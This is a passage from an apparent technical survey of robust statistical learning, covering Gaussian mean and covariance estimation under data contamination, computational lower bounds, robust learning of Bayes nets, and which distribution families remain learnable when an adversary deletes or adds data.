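Step 4 fails under TV contamination. If the adversary reflects the tail along some direction, the variance in that direction is 0.997, so the direction falls in "the rest", where the algorithm relies on the sample mean.

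The algorithm's error in TV distance is close to the slab method's ε/√2, and the lower bound is about ε/2. Reducing the excess over ε/√2 to order ε/√β takes time of order (1/ε)^β, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of samples.

The two models separate only if the learner knows that the clean data are Gaussian, or at least symmetric and smooth near their mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that for general distributions with Gaussian-like tails, no method can avoid an error of order ε√log(1/ε), even in one dimension. This family includes lopsided distributions, so a learner cannot tell whether an extra 1% of the data in one tail is genuine.

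### When the covariance is unknown

Estimating the covariance matrix robustly amounts to estimating the averages of many quadratic functions of the data. For example, the average of (u·X)² is the variance along a direction u. The values of a quadratic function are skewed, so their median is not a good estimate of their average. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the fact that each function is a weighted sum of squared Gaussians. If two such sums differ substantially, most of the difference must lie near their averages, where outliers do limited harm. This lets them improve a rough estimate repeatedly until the error is O(ε).

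The algorithm's running time is polynomial in d but quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, because it contains the factor (1/ε)^(O(log⁴(1/ε))), which grows faster than any power of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 10^900 at ε = 1%, so the result is theoretical.

In polynomial time, the best error is a logarithmic factor worse. The filter can achieve error of order ε·log(1/ε). *Polynomial-Time Sum-of-Squares Can Robustly Estimate Mean and Covariance of Gaussians Optimally* (2021) uses convex optimization to reach error ε up to powers of log(1/ε). Both methods work even under strong contamination. For Huber contamination with unknown covariance, *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) still lists achieving error O(ε) in polynomial time as an open problem.

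If deletions are allowed, an SQ algorithm again needs super-polynomial time to estimate the covariance with an error below order ε·log(1/ε) in the worst direction. So for a Gaussian with unknown covariance, the models differ in what researchers can prove to be hard, but it is still open whether they differ in what polynomial-time algorithms can achieve.

### Faster algorithms and more problems

The 2017 algorithm for the mean needs a number of samples that is a large power of d/ε, and its running time grows at least as Nd². *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) brought both close to the minimum. Its algorithm needs about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and takes time of about Nd + 1/ε^(2+c) to reach error O(ε/c), for any small c > 0. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1%, N is about 10⁸ and Nd, the number of entries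 in the data table, is about 10¹². An algorithm with a running time of order Nd² would need about 10¹⁶ steps.

Older fast filters save time by choosing a direction of large variance at random, so the adversary cannot hide outliers in directions that the filter does not check. The additive-only algorithm needs many such directions, nearly perpendicular to one another. If only a few directions dominate the variance, repeated random choices give almost the same direction each time. The 2023 algorithm filters along all the random directions together if they differ enough. Otherwise, it sets one dominant direction aside and continues in the remaining ones. It sets aside only a small number of directions in total and estimates the mean along them separately.

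The same paper solves linear regression, where each record has d Gaussian inputs x and an output y = β·x + noise, and the goal is to estimate β. Among records with similar values of y, the inputs are nearly Gaussian and their mean is proportional to β, so a robust estimate of that mean gives an estimate of β. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the error is O(σε). This was the first polynomial-time algorithm to achieve that bound, and earlier ones had an extra factor of at least √log(1/ε).

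The 2024 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues covers problems in which the unknown vector is sparse, with at most k of its d coordinates nonzero. Finding the sparse direction with the largest variance is computationally hard, so the algorithm instead finds the k × k blocks of the covariance matrix that deviate most from their clean values, which is computationally easy. It either removes outliers using about log(1/ε) such blocks at once, or ends up with at most about k²·log(1/ε) suspicious coordinates. It then runs the ordinary additive-only algorithm on the suspicious coordinates and uses the sample mean on the others. The error is O(ε) with about k²·log(d)/ε² samples. With 10 nonzero coordinates out of 100,000 and ε = 1%, this is about 12 million samples, compared with a billion for a method that ignores sparsity.

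Their algorithm for principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, also achieves error of order ε when the variance is the same in all other directions. Before that, the only algorithm with this error took quasi-polynomial time, even for problems without sparsity.

### Gaps that additions alone can create

Like deletions, additive contamination can cause computational difficulty. In some problems, it increases the number of samples that fast algorithms need, even when no data is deleted.

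One such problem is estimating a covariance matrix so that the variance in every direction is correct to within a factor of 2. Suppose the clean data have variance 0.4 along a hidden direction and 1 in all others, and that ε = 1%. An additive adversary can put the outliers about 7.7 units from the centre along the hidden direction, half on each side, which raises the variance there to 1. The first three moments of the contaminated data then match those of a standard Gaussian. With 10,000 coordinates, the outliers are not unusually far from the centre, because they add only about 59 to a squared distance of 10,000, which varies by about 141 between clean points.

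Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart use a construction of this type to show that SQ algorithms need either close to d² samples or exponential time. Without a time limit, order d samples are enough. In the example, ignoring constants, these bounds are 10⁸ and 10⁴ samples.

The gap narrows when there are few outliers. According to *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025), earlier polynomial-time algorithms needed on the order of εd² samples, while the paper's algorithm needs about d, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is well below 1/√d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1%, this reduces the requirement from about 100,000 samples to about 10,000. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) also gives polynomial-time algorithms that need fewer samples when the contamination is lower. Both results hold under strong contamination, so the improvement remains even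 when the adversary can delete samples.

Estimating a sparse mean has a similar gap. Suppose that 100 coordinates have mean 0.1 and all the others have mean 0. With clean data, the learner averages each coordinate and keeps the large averages. If ε = 10%, an additive adversary can place the outliers at −0.9 in each of the 100 coordinates, so that each averages exactly 0. Within a single coordinate, the only remaining sign of the nonzero mean is a slightly larger variance, and detecting it takes on the order of k² samples, where k is the number of nonzero coordinates. In the SQ model, any algorithm that uses substantially fewer than k² samples needs super-polynomial time, although order k·log d samples would be enough in dimension d without a time limit. The sample size of the 2024 algorithm is therefore nearly the best possible for a fast method.

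The mean of a Gaussian is harder to estimate if the learner knows only that no direction has variance above 1. A direction with lower variance leaves room for outliers, as in the covariance example. At ε = 1% and a clean variance of 2/3, an additive adversary can move the mean by 0.059 without raising the variance above 1. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) gives a Huber corruption that matches three moments and hides a shift of √ε/100. Fast algorithms then appear to need about d² samples to reach an error of smaller order than √ε. However, the constant is so small that √ε/100 exceeds ε only when ε is below 0.01%.

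Huber contamination, which only adds outliers, can also increase the number of samples a problem requires, even with unlimited running time. With clean data, testing whether a d-dimensional Gaussian has mean 0 or a mean at least a fixed distance from 0 takes on the order of √d samples. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that every test needs on the order of d samples, as many as estimating the mean, if Huber contamination may make up a fraction of the data equal to one hundredth of that distance.

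### Other evidence for the lower bound

An SQ lower bound applies only to SQ algorithms, so researchers have also studied the hidden-direction problem, which they call non-Gaussian component analysis, for other classes of algorithms. The table shows roughly how many samples each class needs when the first m moments along the hidden direction match those of a Gaussian. Without a time limit, about d samples are enough.

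| Class of algorithms | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Statistical queries | d^((m+1)/2) |
| Low-degree polynomial tests | d^((m+1)/2) |
| Sum-of-squares programs | d^((m+1)/2) |
| Polynomial threshold tests | d^(m/4) |

A low-degree test computes a polynomial of the data whose average differs clearly between the two cases. For this problem, such tests are essentially equivalent to SQ algorithms, so the second row adds little independent evidence.

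The sum-of-squares method is a series of increasingly large convex optimization problems, and it includes many algorithms that the SQ model does not capture. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the bound for this method in 2024. With too few samples, the method cannot rule out a hidden direction along which the data are corrupted, even when the data are purely Gaussian. For the Gaussian mean under TV contamination, one of their corollaries shows that the method needs about d^(k/2) samples to reduce the error from order ε√log(1/ε) by a factor of k². An error of order ε requires k of order log^(1/4)(1/ε), the same exponent as in the SQ bound.

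Many sum-of-squares algorithms for robust problems include a variable for each sample that marks whether the sample is corrupted. The theorem does not cover programs with these variables. The paper predicts that adding them would not help much, but does not prove it.

Polynomial threshold tests also compute a low-degree polynomial of the data, but they succeed whenever the polynomial usually falls on the correct side of a threshold. The 2025 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives a simple example where this difference matters. One distribution gives exactly 0 in 99% of cases, another gives a tiny number δ in 99% of cases, and both otherwise give a standard Gaussian value. Checking whether a single observation exceeds δ/2 distinguishes them almost perfectly. But if δ is small enough, no polynomial of moderate degree succeeds as a low-degree test, because the rare Gaussian values make its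 standard deviation too large.

For the hidden-direction problem, threshold tests provably need at least about d^(m/4) samples unless their degree grows as a power of d. This bound is lower than the one for SQ algorithms, but it cannot be improved in general. For some distributions with m matching moments, about d^(−m/4) of the data lies about d^(1/4) from the centre along the hidden direction. This adds about √d to a point's squared distance from the centre, which is comparable to the normal variation between points. With a suitable constant, the learner can find these points by their distance alone. In 10,000 dimensions with m = 8, this takes about 10⁸ samples, compared with 10¹⁶ under the SQ bound. An SQ algorithm could query how often such distances occur, but it would need a tolerance of about d^(−m/4), which counts as d^(m/2) samples.

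The trick does not work against the adversary in the Gaussian lower bound, because the polynomial there changes the data only within about √log(1/ε) of the centre. At ε = 1%, this adds about 5 to a squared distance that varies by 141.

Lattice-based algorithms depart further from the SQ predictions. Suppose the data along the hidden direction take only equally spaced values, such as whole numbers. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear equation, and the hidden whole numbers must satisfy the same equation. LLL, a classical method for finding short vectors in a lattice, can recover the numbers from this equation, which then give the direction. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) and *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) independently proposed algorithms of this type. They need only on the order of d samples, no matter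 how many moments match.

The SQ bound originally required the hidden distribution to be fairly close to a Gaussian in another sense, which excluded discrete distributions. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) removed that condition. The bound now covers cases that lattice algorithms solve in polynomial time, so SQ hardness does not always imply computational hardness.

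These algorithms rely on exact arithmetic relations, and a small amount of noise along the hidden direction makes them fail. In the robust Gaussian problem, the hidden distribution has a smooth density, so no such relations exist.

There is also stronger evidence for some hidden distributions that are mixtures of Gaussians, because a fast algorithm for them would break the standard cryptographic assumption that the learning with errors problem is hard. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that nobody has found a similar reduction for robust mean or covariance estimation, and that learning with errors does not seem to be the right starting point for one.

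## 2016–2021: Bayes nets with a known graph

The bits of a Bernoulli product distribution are independent, which is rarely true of real records. Patients with a fever are more likely to have a cough, for example, because one illness can cause both. Bayes nets are a standard way to model such dependence, and they were an early test of whether the 2016 filter works beyond Gaussians and independent bits.

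### A graph and a table

A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows that never form a cycle. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Given its parents' values, a variable does not depend on any other variable that comes before it. If the variables are binary, the rest of the description is a table with one cell for each variable and each combination of its parents' values (a parent configuration). The cell contains the probability that the variable is 1 in that configuration.

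Suppose a rare disease can cause a fever and a cough, so that arrows run from the disease to each symptom. The table then has five cells:

| Variable | Parent configuration | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | none | 1% |
| Fever | no disease | 5% |
| Fever | disease | 80% |
| Cough | no disease | 10% |
| Cough | disease | 70% |

The probability that a patient has the disease and a fever but no cough is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24%. Fever and cough are correlated in the whole population, but independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it.

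Without the arrows, each variable has one cell, and the net is a Bernoulli product distribution. With a third arrow from fever to cough, the table has seven cells and can describe any distribution over three bits. In general, d bits with at most f parents each need at most 2^f·d cells. A thousand bits with at most three parents each need at most 8,000 cells, while an arbitrary distribution over a thousand bits needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 numbers.

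If the graph is known and the data are clean, learning is easy. The maximum-likelihood estimate of each cell is the observed frequency, as Abbeel, Koller and Ng note in *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time & Sample Complexity* (2012). A million clean records include about 10,000 patients with the disease, so the fever rate among them is accurate to about 0.4 percentage points. In *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016), Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, this method reaches TV error ε with about 2^f·d/ε² samples and no method can do much better.

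### Rare configurations

Corruption makes the task harder because each conditional probability is estimated only from the records with the matching parent configuration, and an adversary who corrupts a small share of all the data can control a large share of those records.

Suppose ε = 2% and the adversary wants to hide the link between the disease and fever. The table shows the best attack in each model for a million records.

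| Contamination | Records with the disease | Of these, with fever | Apparent fever rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Huber | 29,800 | 7,840 | 26% |
| TV | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

Huber's adversary adds 20,000 fake patients who have the disease but no fever. The TV adversary replaces the 8,000 genuine cases that have fever with cases that don't. This uses less than half its budget and leaves the disease at its true rate of 1%. As with the rare coin, Huber's adversary has to leave 98% of the genuine cases in the data.

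More generally, if a configuration has probability π, a TV adversary can change the corresponding cell by ε/π by flipping the variable in a fraction ε of the records. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng and Lin, 2021) shows that even a strong adversary can change it by at most 4ε/π if the configuration occurs in at least a fraction 2ε of the records.

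A single wrong cell adds little TV error here. The disease affects only 1% of patients, so even a completely wrong fever rate for them changes the distribution by at most 1%. But errors in many cells add up. Suppose there are 100 independent diseases of this kind, each with its own symptom, and Huber's adversary adds 2% of patients who have every disease and no symptoms. Each of the 100 symptom rates then appears to be 26% instead of 80%. A learner that used these rates would be at a TV distance of about 0.36 from the truth, even with the correct prevalence of every disease.

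### Filling in the missing cells

No real patient has a hundred diseases, so those fake records are easy to find. A less obvious attack shows why the 2016 filter needs to change. Suppose the data describe 100 switches and 100 lamps. Each switch is on or off with equal probability, and each lamp matches its switch 80% of the time. Huber's adversary adds fake records that make up 1% of the data, in which the switches are random and every lamp is the opposite of its switch.

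Each bit still equals 1 with probability 1/2, and bits from different pairs are still uncorrelated. In the covariance matrix, only the covariance between each lamp and its own switch changes, falling from 0.15 to 0.146. The learner does not know the original value, so it sees no sign of corruption. The estimated rate at which lamps match their switches falls from 80% to 79.2%, which gives a TV error of about 0.08 for 100 pairs and 0.68 for 10,000.

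Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks*, solve this by expanding each record into a longer vector F with one entry per cell of the table. If the cell's parent configuration occurs in the record, the entry is the observed value of the variable. Otherwise, the record contains no information about the cell, and the entry is the learner's current estimate q of that cell. With the table above as the current estimate, a patient with the disease and a fever but no cough becomes

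(1, 0.05, 1, 0.10, 0).

The entries 0.05 and 0.10 are fillers for the two cells that apply only to patients without the disease. With an empty graph there are no fillers, and F is the record itself.

When the estimates are correct, the covariance matrix of F on clean data is diagonal, as it is for independent bits. There are two cases:

- Two cells of the same variable, such as fever with and without the disease, never apply to the same record. At least one of the two entries is a filler and does not vary, so the covariance is zero.
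- For cells of different variables, take the variable that comes later in the graph. Whatever the earlier variables are, its entry equals the cell's true probability on average. Knowing the earlier entry therefore does not help to predict the later one, and the covariance is again zero.

If the fillers were 0, the two fever cells would have a covariance of about −0.0004 even in clean data, because at least one of them would always be 0.

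A diagonal entry of the matrix is πp(1 − p), where π is the probability of the configuration and p is the cell's true value. The sum of the entries along any direction also satisfies the Gaussian tail bound that the filter for independent bits uses. Cheng and colleagues derive this from Azuma's inequality, which requires only that each entry be correct on average given the earlier ones.

### The filter for Bayes nets

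The algorithm then filters the expanded records much as the 2016 algorithm filters independent bits. In each round it recomputes the observed frequencies q and uses them as the fillers. It then forms the matrix of average pairwise products of the deviations F − q, sets the diagonal to zero, and finds the eigenvalue λ with the largest absolute value. It outputs q once λ is at most of order ε·log(1/ε)/α, where α is the probability of the rarest parent configuration.

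In the lamp example, the top eigenvalue is about 0.31. Its eigenvector has one sign on the cells for lamps whose switch is on and the opposite sign on the cells for lamps whose switch is off. Projecting onto it therefore amounts to counting the lamps that disagree with their switches. A clean record has about 20 such lamps, with a standard deviation of 4, while a fake record has 100. One round of filtering removes all the fake records.

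The proof is harder than for independent bits because the fillers come from the corrupted data. If q is wrong, even the clean records give a non-diagonal matrix. Cheng and colleagues show that this effect is small compared with λ when λ is large, so most of the variance along the top eigenvector must come from outliers. They also show that when λ is small, q must be close to the true table.

As with independent bits, deleting a share ε of the clean records cannot produce a large eigenvalue, so a large eigenvalue always means that records were added. The final error bound includes the remaining error from deletions.

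A NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper judged its techniques quite similar to those of the 2016 product algorithm, and listed the fillers and the diagonal covariance among the new parts. The reviewer had already read a nearly identical version for the same conference in 2016.

### What the theorem guarantees

A good estimate of the table does not always mean a small TV distance. Near 0 or 1, a small absolute error in a cell can be a large relative one. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that the net is c-balanced, meaning that every cell is between c and 1 − c. If Q is the net with table q, then

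TV(P, Q) ≤ (3/c)·√(Σ πₖ(pₖ − qₖ)²),

as long as the right-hand side is at most α. The sum is over all cells k. Errors in rare configurations count for less because of the factor πₖ.

The main theorem assumes that α is at least a constant times ε√log(1/ε)/c. Given about m/ε² samples, where m is the number of cells, the algorithm then outputs a net with TV error of order

ε√log(1/ε)/(αc)

with high probability. It takes time of about Nd²/ε. The sample size and the running time both leave out logarithmic factors.

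The sample size is nearly optimal when most variables have close to the maximum number of parents, because m is then about 2^f·d, as in the lower bound for clean data. With 1,000 variables, three parents each and ε = 1%, the sample size is about 80 million, ignoring constants.

The error does not depend on the number of variables, but the factor 1/(αc) can be large. For c = 0.2, α = 0.25 and ε = 1%, the formula gives 0.43, compared with 0.02 without the factor. If every variable has at most f parents, the balance condition guarantees only that α is at least c^f. For c = 0.2 and f = 3, that lower bound is 0.008, and the theorem covers the worst case only if ε is below about 0.06%.

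These conditions come from requiring a fast algorithm. The minimum-distance method can choose from a fine grid of possible tables, and its error is about 2ε under either model, even when some configurations are rare. But the number of tables on the grid is exponential in m, so the method is slow.

### Experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They compared it with the table of observed frequencies from the corrupted data and with RANSAC, which repeatedly estimates the table from a random subset of the records, in the hope that some subset contains few outliers. For RANSAC, they drew 100 subsets, each containing 10% of the data, and kept the estimate closest to the true net. This favoured RANSAC, because a real learner does not know the true net. The benchmark was the table of observed frequencies from the good records alone.

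| | Random trees | Random graphs | ALARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 820 |
| Variables | about 50 to 500 | 50 | 61 |
| Share of bad records | 10% | 10% | 5% to 40% |
| Number of records | 100,000 to 1 million | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million |
| Source of bad records | independent bits | random tree net | random net |

ALARM is a Bayes net for monitoring patients, with 37 variables that take up to four values each. The researchers split each variable with more than two values into several bits, which gave 61 binary variables. The bad records were artificial, and the good ones were simulated from the net rather than taken from real patients.

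In every trial, the filter had the smallest error of the three methods and almost matched the benchmark. On ALARM, its error grew gradually as the share of bad records increased. The random tables included values arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so those nets were not balanced, and neither was ALARM. This suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than the algorithm needs in practice.

RANSAC fails because a large subset almost always contains outliers. If 10% of the records are bad, the probability that a random subset of 10,000 contains no bad records is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸.

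In all three experiments, the researchers mixed bad records from a fixed distribution into the good data. This is Huber contamination, and they did not choose the distribution to defeat the filter. The experiments therefore do not test deletions or the worst case that the theorem covers.

### Nearly linear time

Computing the observed frequencies takes time proportional to Nd, the size of the data. The 2018 algorithm is slower by a factor of about d/ε, which is 610 for ALARM with 10% bad records. Cheng and Lin removed this factor, up to logarithmic factors, by reducing the problem to robust mean estimation.

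They also expand each record, but they use deviations from the current estimate. If a cell's parent configuration occurs, the entry is the observed value minus qₖ, and otherwise it is 0. On clean data, the average of entry k is

πₖ(pₖ − qₖ).

Suppose the learner estimates that 70% of patients with the disease have a fever, and the true rate is 80%. The average of this entry is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Dividing by the 1% rate of the disease gives 0.1, the amount by which the estimate is too low.

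With corrupted data, the learner must replace the average with a robust mean estimator, and any good one works. The estimate is not exact, partly because an error in q also distorts the covariance of the expanded records, so each round reduces the error by only a constant factor. The observed frequencies give an initial error of order ε√d, times a factor that depends on α and c, so about log d rounds are enough.

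Before each round, the algorithm divides every entry by its estimated standard deviation, √(πₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)), so that the clean data have variance close to 1 in every direction. Standard robust mean estimators need this, and they also need the mean and covariance of the good points to stay nearly the same when any small share of them is missing. Cheng and Lin prove that the expanded records meet this second condition. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a filter designed for Bayes nets, so later improvements in robust mean estimation can carry over.

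One obstacle is that the length of an expanded record, m, can be much larger than d. ALARM has 820 cells but only 61 variables. However, each record matches exactly one parent configuration per variable, so at most d entries are nonzero. Existing fast estimators score each point by how far out it lies in many high-variance directions at once, and they approximate the scores with random projections. Cheng and Lin show how to compute these scores in time roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries, so the total time is about Nd.

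| | 2018 algorithm | 2021 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Nd²/ε | Nd |
| Required α | ε√log(1/ε)/c | ε^(2/3)/c^(1/3) |
| TV error | ε√log(1/ε)/(αc) | ε√log(1/ε)/√(αc) |
| Error formula for ε = 1%, α = 0.25, c = 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The table omits constants, and logarithmic factors in the running times and in the 2021 condition on α. The newer error bound is smaller, but for fixed c and small ε the newer algorithm requires a larger α. Cheng and Lin leave open whether the dependence on α and c is necessary. Arulandu and colleagues call a nearly optimal algorithm for independent bits a prerequisite for similar results on graphical models such as Bayes nets.

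### Other adversaries

Both algorithms assume strong contamination, so their guarantees also hold under TV and Huber contamination. For Gaussian means, restricting the adversary to adding samples lets fast algorithms avoid the factor √log(1/ε). Nobody appears to have published a comparable result for Bayes nets, so it is unclear how much Huber's assumption would help a fast learner.

Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learning Meets Graph Structure Sampling*, instead limit the adversary by KL divergence. The contaminated distribution P′ may be any distribution whose KL divergence from P, the average under P′ of log(P′(x)/P(x)), is at most η. The divergence is infinite if P′ contains an outcome that P never produces, so the adversary cannot add impossible records. Deleting records adds much less divergence. If the adversary deletes a share ε of P and rescales the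 rest, P′(x)/P(x) never exceeds 1/(1 − ε), so the divergence is at most log(1/(1 − ε)), or about ε when ε is small.

Their learner achieves TV error of order √η without requiring a balanced net. Applying the 2018 algorithm directly would give √(η·log(1/η)) and still require balance. But for an adversary who only deletes 1% of the data, √η is 0.1, while the 2018 bound is of order 0.02 when α and c are not small.

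The result covers two kinds of net. In the first, each variable has at most one parent, and the learner does not know the graph. In the second, the learner knows which variables are connected but not the directions of the arrows, and the connections cannot form long cycles without shortcuts. For the first kind, the algorithm weights every possible tree by how well it predicted the earlier records. There are too many trees to list, but the algorithm can draw one at random according to the weights by using a classical theorem that counts trees with a determinant.

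### When the graph is unknown

Cheng and colleagues left robust learning with an unknown graph as an open problem, and the NIPS reviewer thought learning the graph was the more interesting question, even with benign noise. Learning with an unknown graph is difficult even when the data are clean. According to Canonne and colleagues, about 2^f·d/ε² samples are still enough, up to logarithmic factors, but the method takes exponential time. Abbeel, Koller and Ng give a polynomial-time algorithm, but it requires limits on both the number of children and the number of parents of each variable.

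Knowing the graph also reduces the data needed for some tests. Suppose each of the d variables has at most one parent, and the learner wants to check whether the bits are independent and fair. Canonne and colleagues show that this takes about √d/ε² samples if the graph is known and at least order d/ε² if it is not. With 10,000 variables, the two differ by a factor of about 100.

Some methods find the graph by testing which variables are independent given the values of others. In *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle*, Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma (2026) study how many of these tests can be wrong before the graph can no longer be identified. For Bayes nets, they prove that a single error can make identification impossible, even when the graph is simple by many common measures. Markov networks, whose edges are undirected, can sometimes be identified despite a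 number of errors exponential in the number of variables.

An adversary can easily cause such errors by hiding a weak dependence between two variables or creating a false one. These errors matter less to a learner who only needs a distribution close to P in TV distance. If a TV adversary with budget ε can make two nets indistinguishable, the nets are at most 2ε apart, even if their graphs differ.

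## 2023: Which families stay learnable when data are added or removed

Gaussians, independent bits and Bayes nets had each needed a separate robustness proof. At NeurIPS 2023, Ben-David and colleagues asked whether one proof could cover every learnable family of distributions, leaving computing time aside. They call a family robustly learnable if some learner has error at most Cε plus sampling error, where the constant C may depend on the family but not on ε or the true distribution.

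For learning yes-or-no rules, the corresponding question has a simple answer. Any class of rules that is learnable from perfectly labelled examples is also learnable when no rule in the class fits the labels exactly. For distributions, the answer depends on what the adversary can do:

- If a family is learnable from clean data, it is also learnable under Huber contamination. The error is at most 2ε relative to the true distribution P, or 3ε relative to the contaminated distribution P′.
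- Some families are learnable from clean data but not under subtractive contamination, whatever the constant C.
- If a family is learnable under subtractive contamination with error Cε, it is also learnable under TV contamination, with error at most (2C + 4)ε.

Deletion therefore determines which families stay learnable. Once a learner can handle deletion, added data worsen its error guarantee by only a constant factor.

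### A family with a marker

The counterexample is a family in which a small part of each distribution identifies the rest. Every data point is a pair of whole numbers. Let A₁, A₂, … be a list of all finite, non-empty sets of whole numbers, and let g be an increasing function that grows faster than linearly, such as g(j) = j². For each i and j, the family contains the distribution

P = (1 − 1/j)·point(0, 0) + (1/j − 1/g(j))·uniform(Aᵢ × {2j+1}) + (1/g(j))·point(i, 2j+2).

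Here point(a, b) always produces the pair (a, b). The middle part produces a random member of Aᵢ, paired with 2j+1. With g(j) = j² and j = 10, the three parts have weights 90%, 9% and 1%.

The first part is a default point that all the distributions share. The second is hard to learn because Aᵢ can be any finite set, however large. The third is the marker, whose first number is the position of Aᵢ in the list and whose second gives j, so a single sample of it identifies the distribution.

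With clean data, the learner looks for a marker. If it finds one, it outputs the corresponding distribution, which is exactly right. Otherwise, it outputs the distribution that always gives (0, 0), which is off by 1/j. This is good enough if 1/j is at most the target accuracy α. If 1/j is larger than α, the marker has weight at least 1/g(1/α), so log(1/δ)·g(1/α) samples contain it with probability at least 1 − δ. For g(j) = j², about 460 samples are enough for accuracy 0.1 with probability 99%.

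Suppose the adversary deletes the marker, which takes a budget of 1% when j = 10. The remaining data are about 90.9% default points and 9.1% members of Aᵢ. The learner can still find j from the second number in the pairs, but must infer Aᵢ from the members that appear in the sample.

Suppose Aᵢ is a random half of the numbers from 1 to M, where M is far larger than the sample. The members that the learner sees give no information about the other numbers, each of which is still as likely to be in Aᵢ as not. The best the learner can do is spread the 9.1% evenly over all M numbers, which puts half of that weight outside Aᵢ. The error is about 4.5%, and more data doesn't help, because for any sample size the family contains sets with a much larger M.

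The proof uses a lemma from *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2023). If Aᵢ can be any subset of the first 4k numbers and has total weight γ, then no learner with fewer than k samples can guarantee an error of γ/8 with probability 6/7.

An error of 4.5% at a budget of 1% would still be compatible with a constant of C = 5. But j can be any whole number. With j = 1,000, the adversary needs a budget of only one in a million to delete the marker, and the error is about 0.05%, or 500 times the budget. In general, the ratio of error to budget is about j/2, so no constant works for the whole family. For the same reason, g must grow faster than linearly. If g(j) were 20j, the ratio would never exceed about 10.

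The function g can grow only slightly faster than linearly, so a family of this type may need barely more than 1/α samples from clean data, whereas estimating the bias of a single coin takes on the order of 1/α² samples. A family can therefore be very easy to learn from clean data but not learnable when data are deleted.

For every constant C, Ben-David and colleagues construct a similar family, with g(j) = 32Cj², in which no learner can guarantee an error of Cε under deletion, even if it knows ε. This holds for every positive ε up to 1/(16C).

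### What remains possible under deletion

These results rule out an error proportional to ε, but a weaker guarantee holds for every learnable family, even under TV contamination. By the wheel argument, a sample of N contaminated points is identical to a clean sample with probability at least 1 − εN. A learner that uses only 1/(10ε) points therefore has at least a 90% chance of receiving data identical to a clean sample. Running the learner on many separate batches and keeping a result close to most of the others makes failure unlikely.

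This method's error goes to zero as ε does, because a smaller ε allows larger batches. The guarantee is semi-agnostic, but the rate depends on the family. For the marker family with g(j) = j², the error is of order √ε.

### Why added points cannot hide the marker

Under Huber contamination, the marker keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its original weight. With j = 10 and ε = 2%, the true marker still makes up about 0.98% of the data, or about ten points in a sample of 1,000.

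The adversary can add fake markers, which would fool a learner who trusts the first marker in the data. But the sample contains only about 20 added points, so the markers identify at most about 21 candidate distributions. The true one is almost certainly among them, and the learner can test each against fresh data.

Suppose a fake marker points to a set that shares no members with Aᵢ. The corresponding distribution assigns 9% probability to pairs from that set, but only the adversary's points can be there, and they make up at most 2% of the data. This candidate is therefore off by at least 7 percentage points on that event, whereas the true distribution is off by at most 2 points on any event, apart from sampling error. A wrong candidate can win only if it fits the data about as well as the true distribution, in which case the two are at most about 2ε apart.

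Under deletion, the learner has no such list, because the true marker never appears.

### The proof for every family

The general proof also builds a list of candidates and tests them on fresh data, but it works without markers. It needs only a learner that works on clean data from the family:

1. Split the data at random into two batches.
2. Run the clean-data learner on every subset of the first batch, and keep all the outputs as candidates.
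3. Choose among the candidates with the minimum-distance method for hypothesis selection, using the second batch.

Under Huber contamination, the choice of which samples come from P does not depend on their values, so the good points in the first batch are an ordinary clean sample from P and make up about a 1 − ε share of the batch. The learner does not know which points these are, but one of the runs in step 2 uses exactly this subset, and its output is close to P with high probability. The other runs may give outputs far from P. Step 3 filters these out and adds the error of 2ε.

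The method doesn't require ε as an input, because it tries subsets of every size. It also needs only a finite number of samples. A first batch of n points gives at most 2ⁿ candidates, and the size of the second batch depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows in proportion to n.

For accuracy 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the proof's formulas require at least 91,000 points in the first batch and about 2.9 billion in the second. The first batch then has more than 10^27,000 subsets, so no computer could run the algorithm. Ben-David and colleagues think an efficient algorithm for such a broad class of problems may be too much to hope for.

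They are not aware of any proof that 2 is the best constant for additive contamination. For agnostic learning, the best constant is known to be 3 for a learner who must output a member of the family, even if the family has only two members, and 2 for a learner who may output any distribution.

If the adversary can also delete data, step 2 no longer works. The good points are then a sample from R, the part of P that the adversary kept. R may not belong to the family, so the clean-data learner has no guarantee on it. But R is a subtractive corruption of P, so replacing the clean-data learner with one that tolerates deletion gives the third result, with the constant 2C + 4.

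### How artificial the counterexample is

The marker family was designed to make learning fail when data are deleted. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) reuse it in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* for adversaries who see the sample, and describe their own problem as "somewhat contrived". However, the family isolates the property that makes deletion dangerous, which is that rare records contain the only usable information about common ones.

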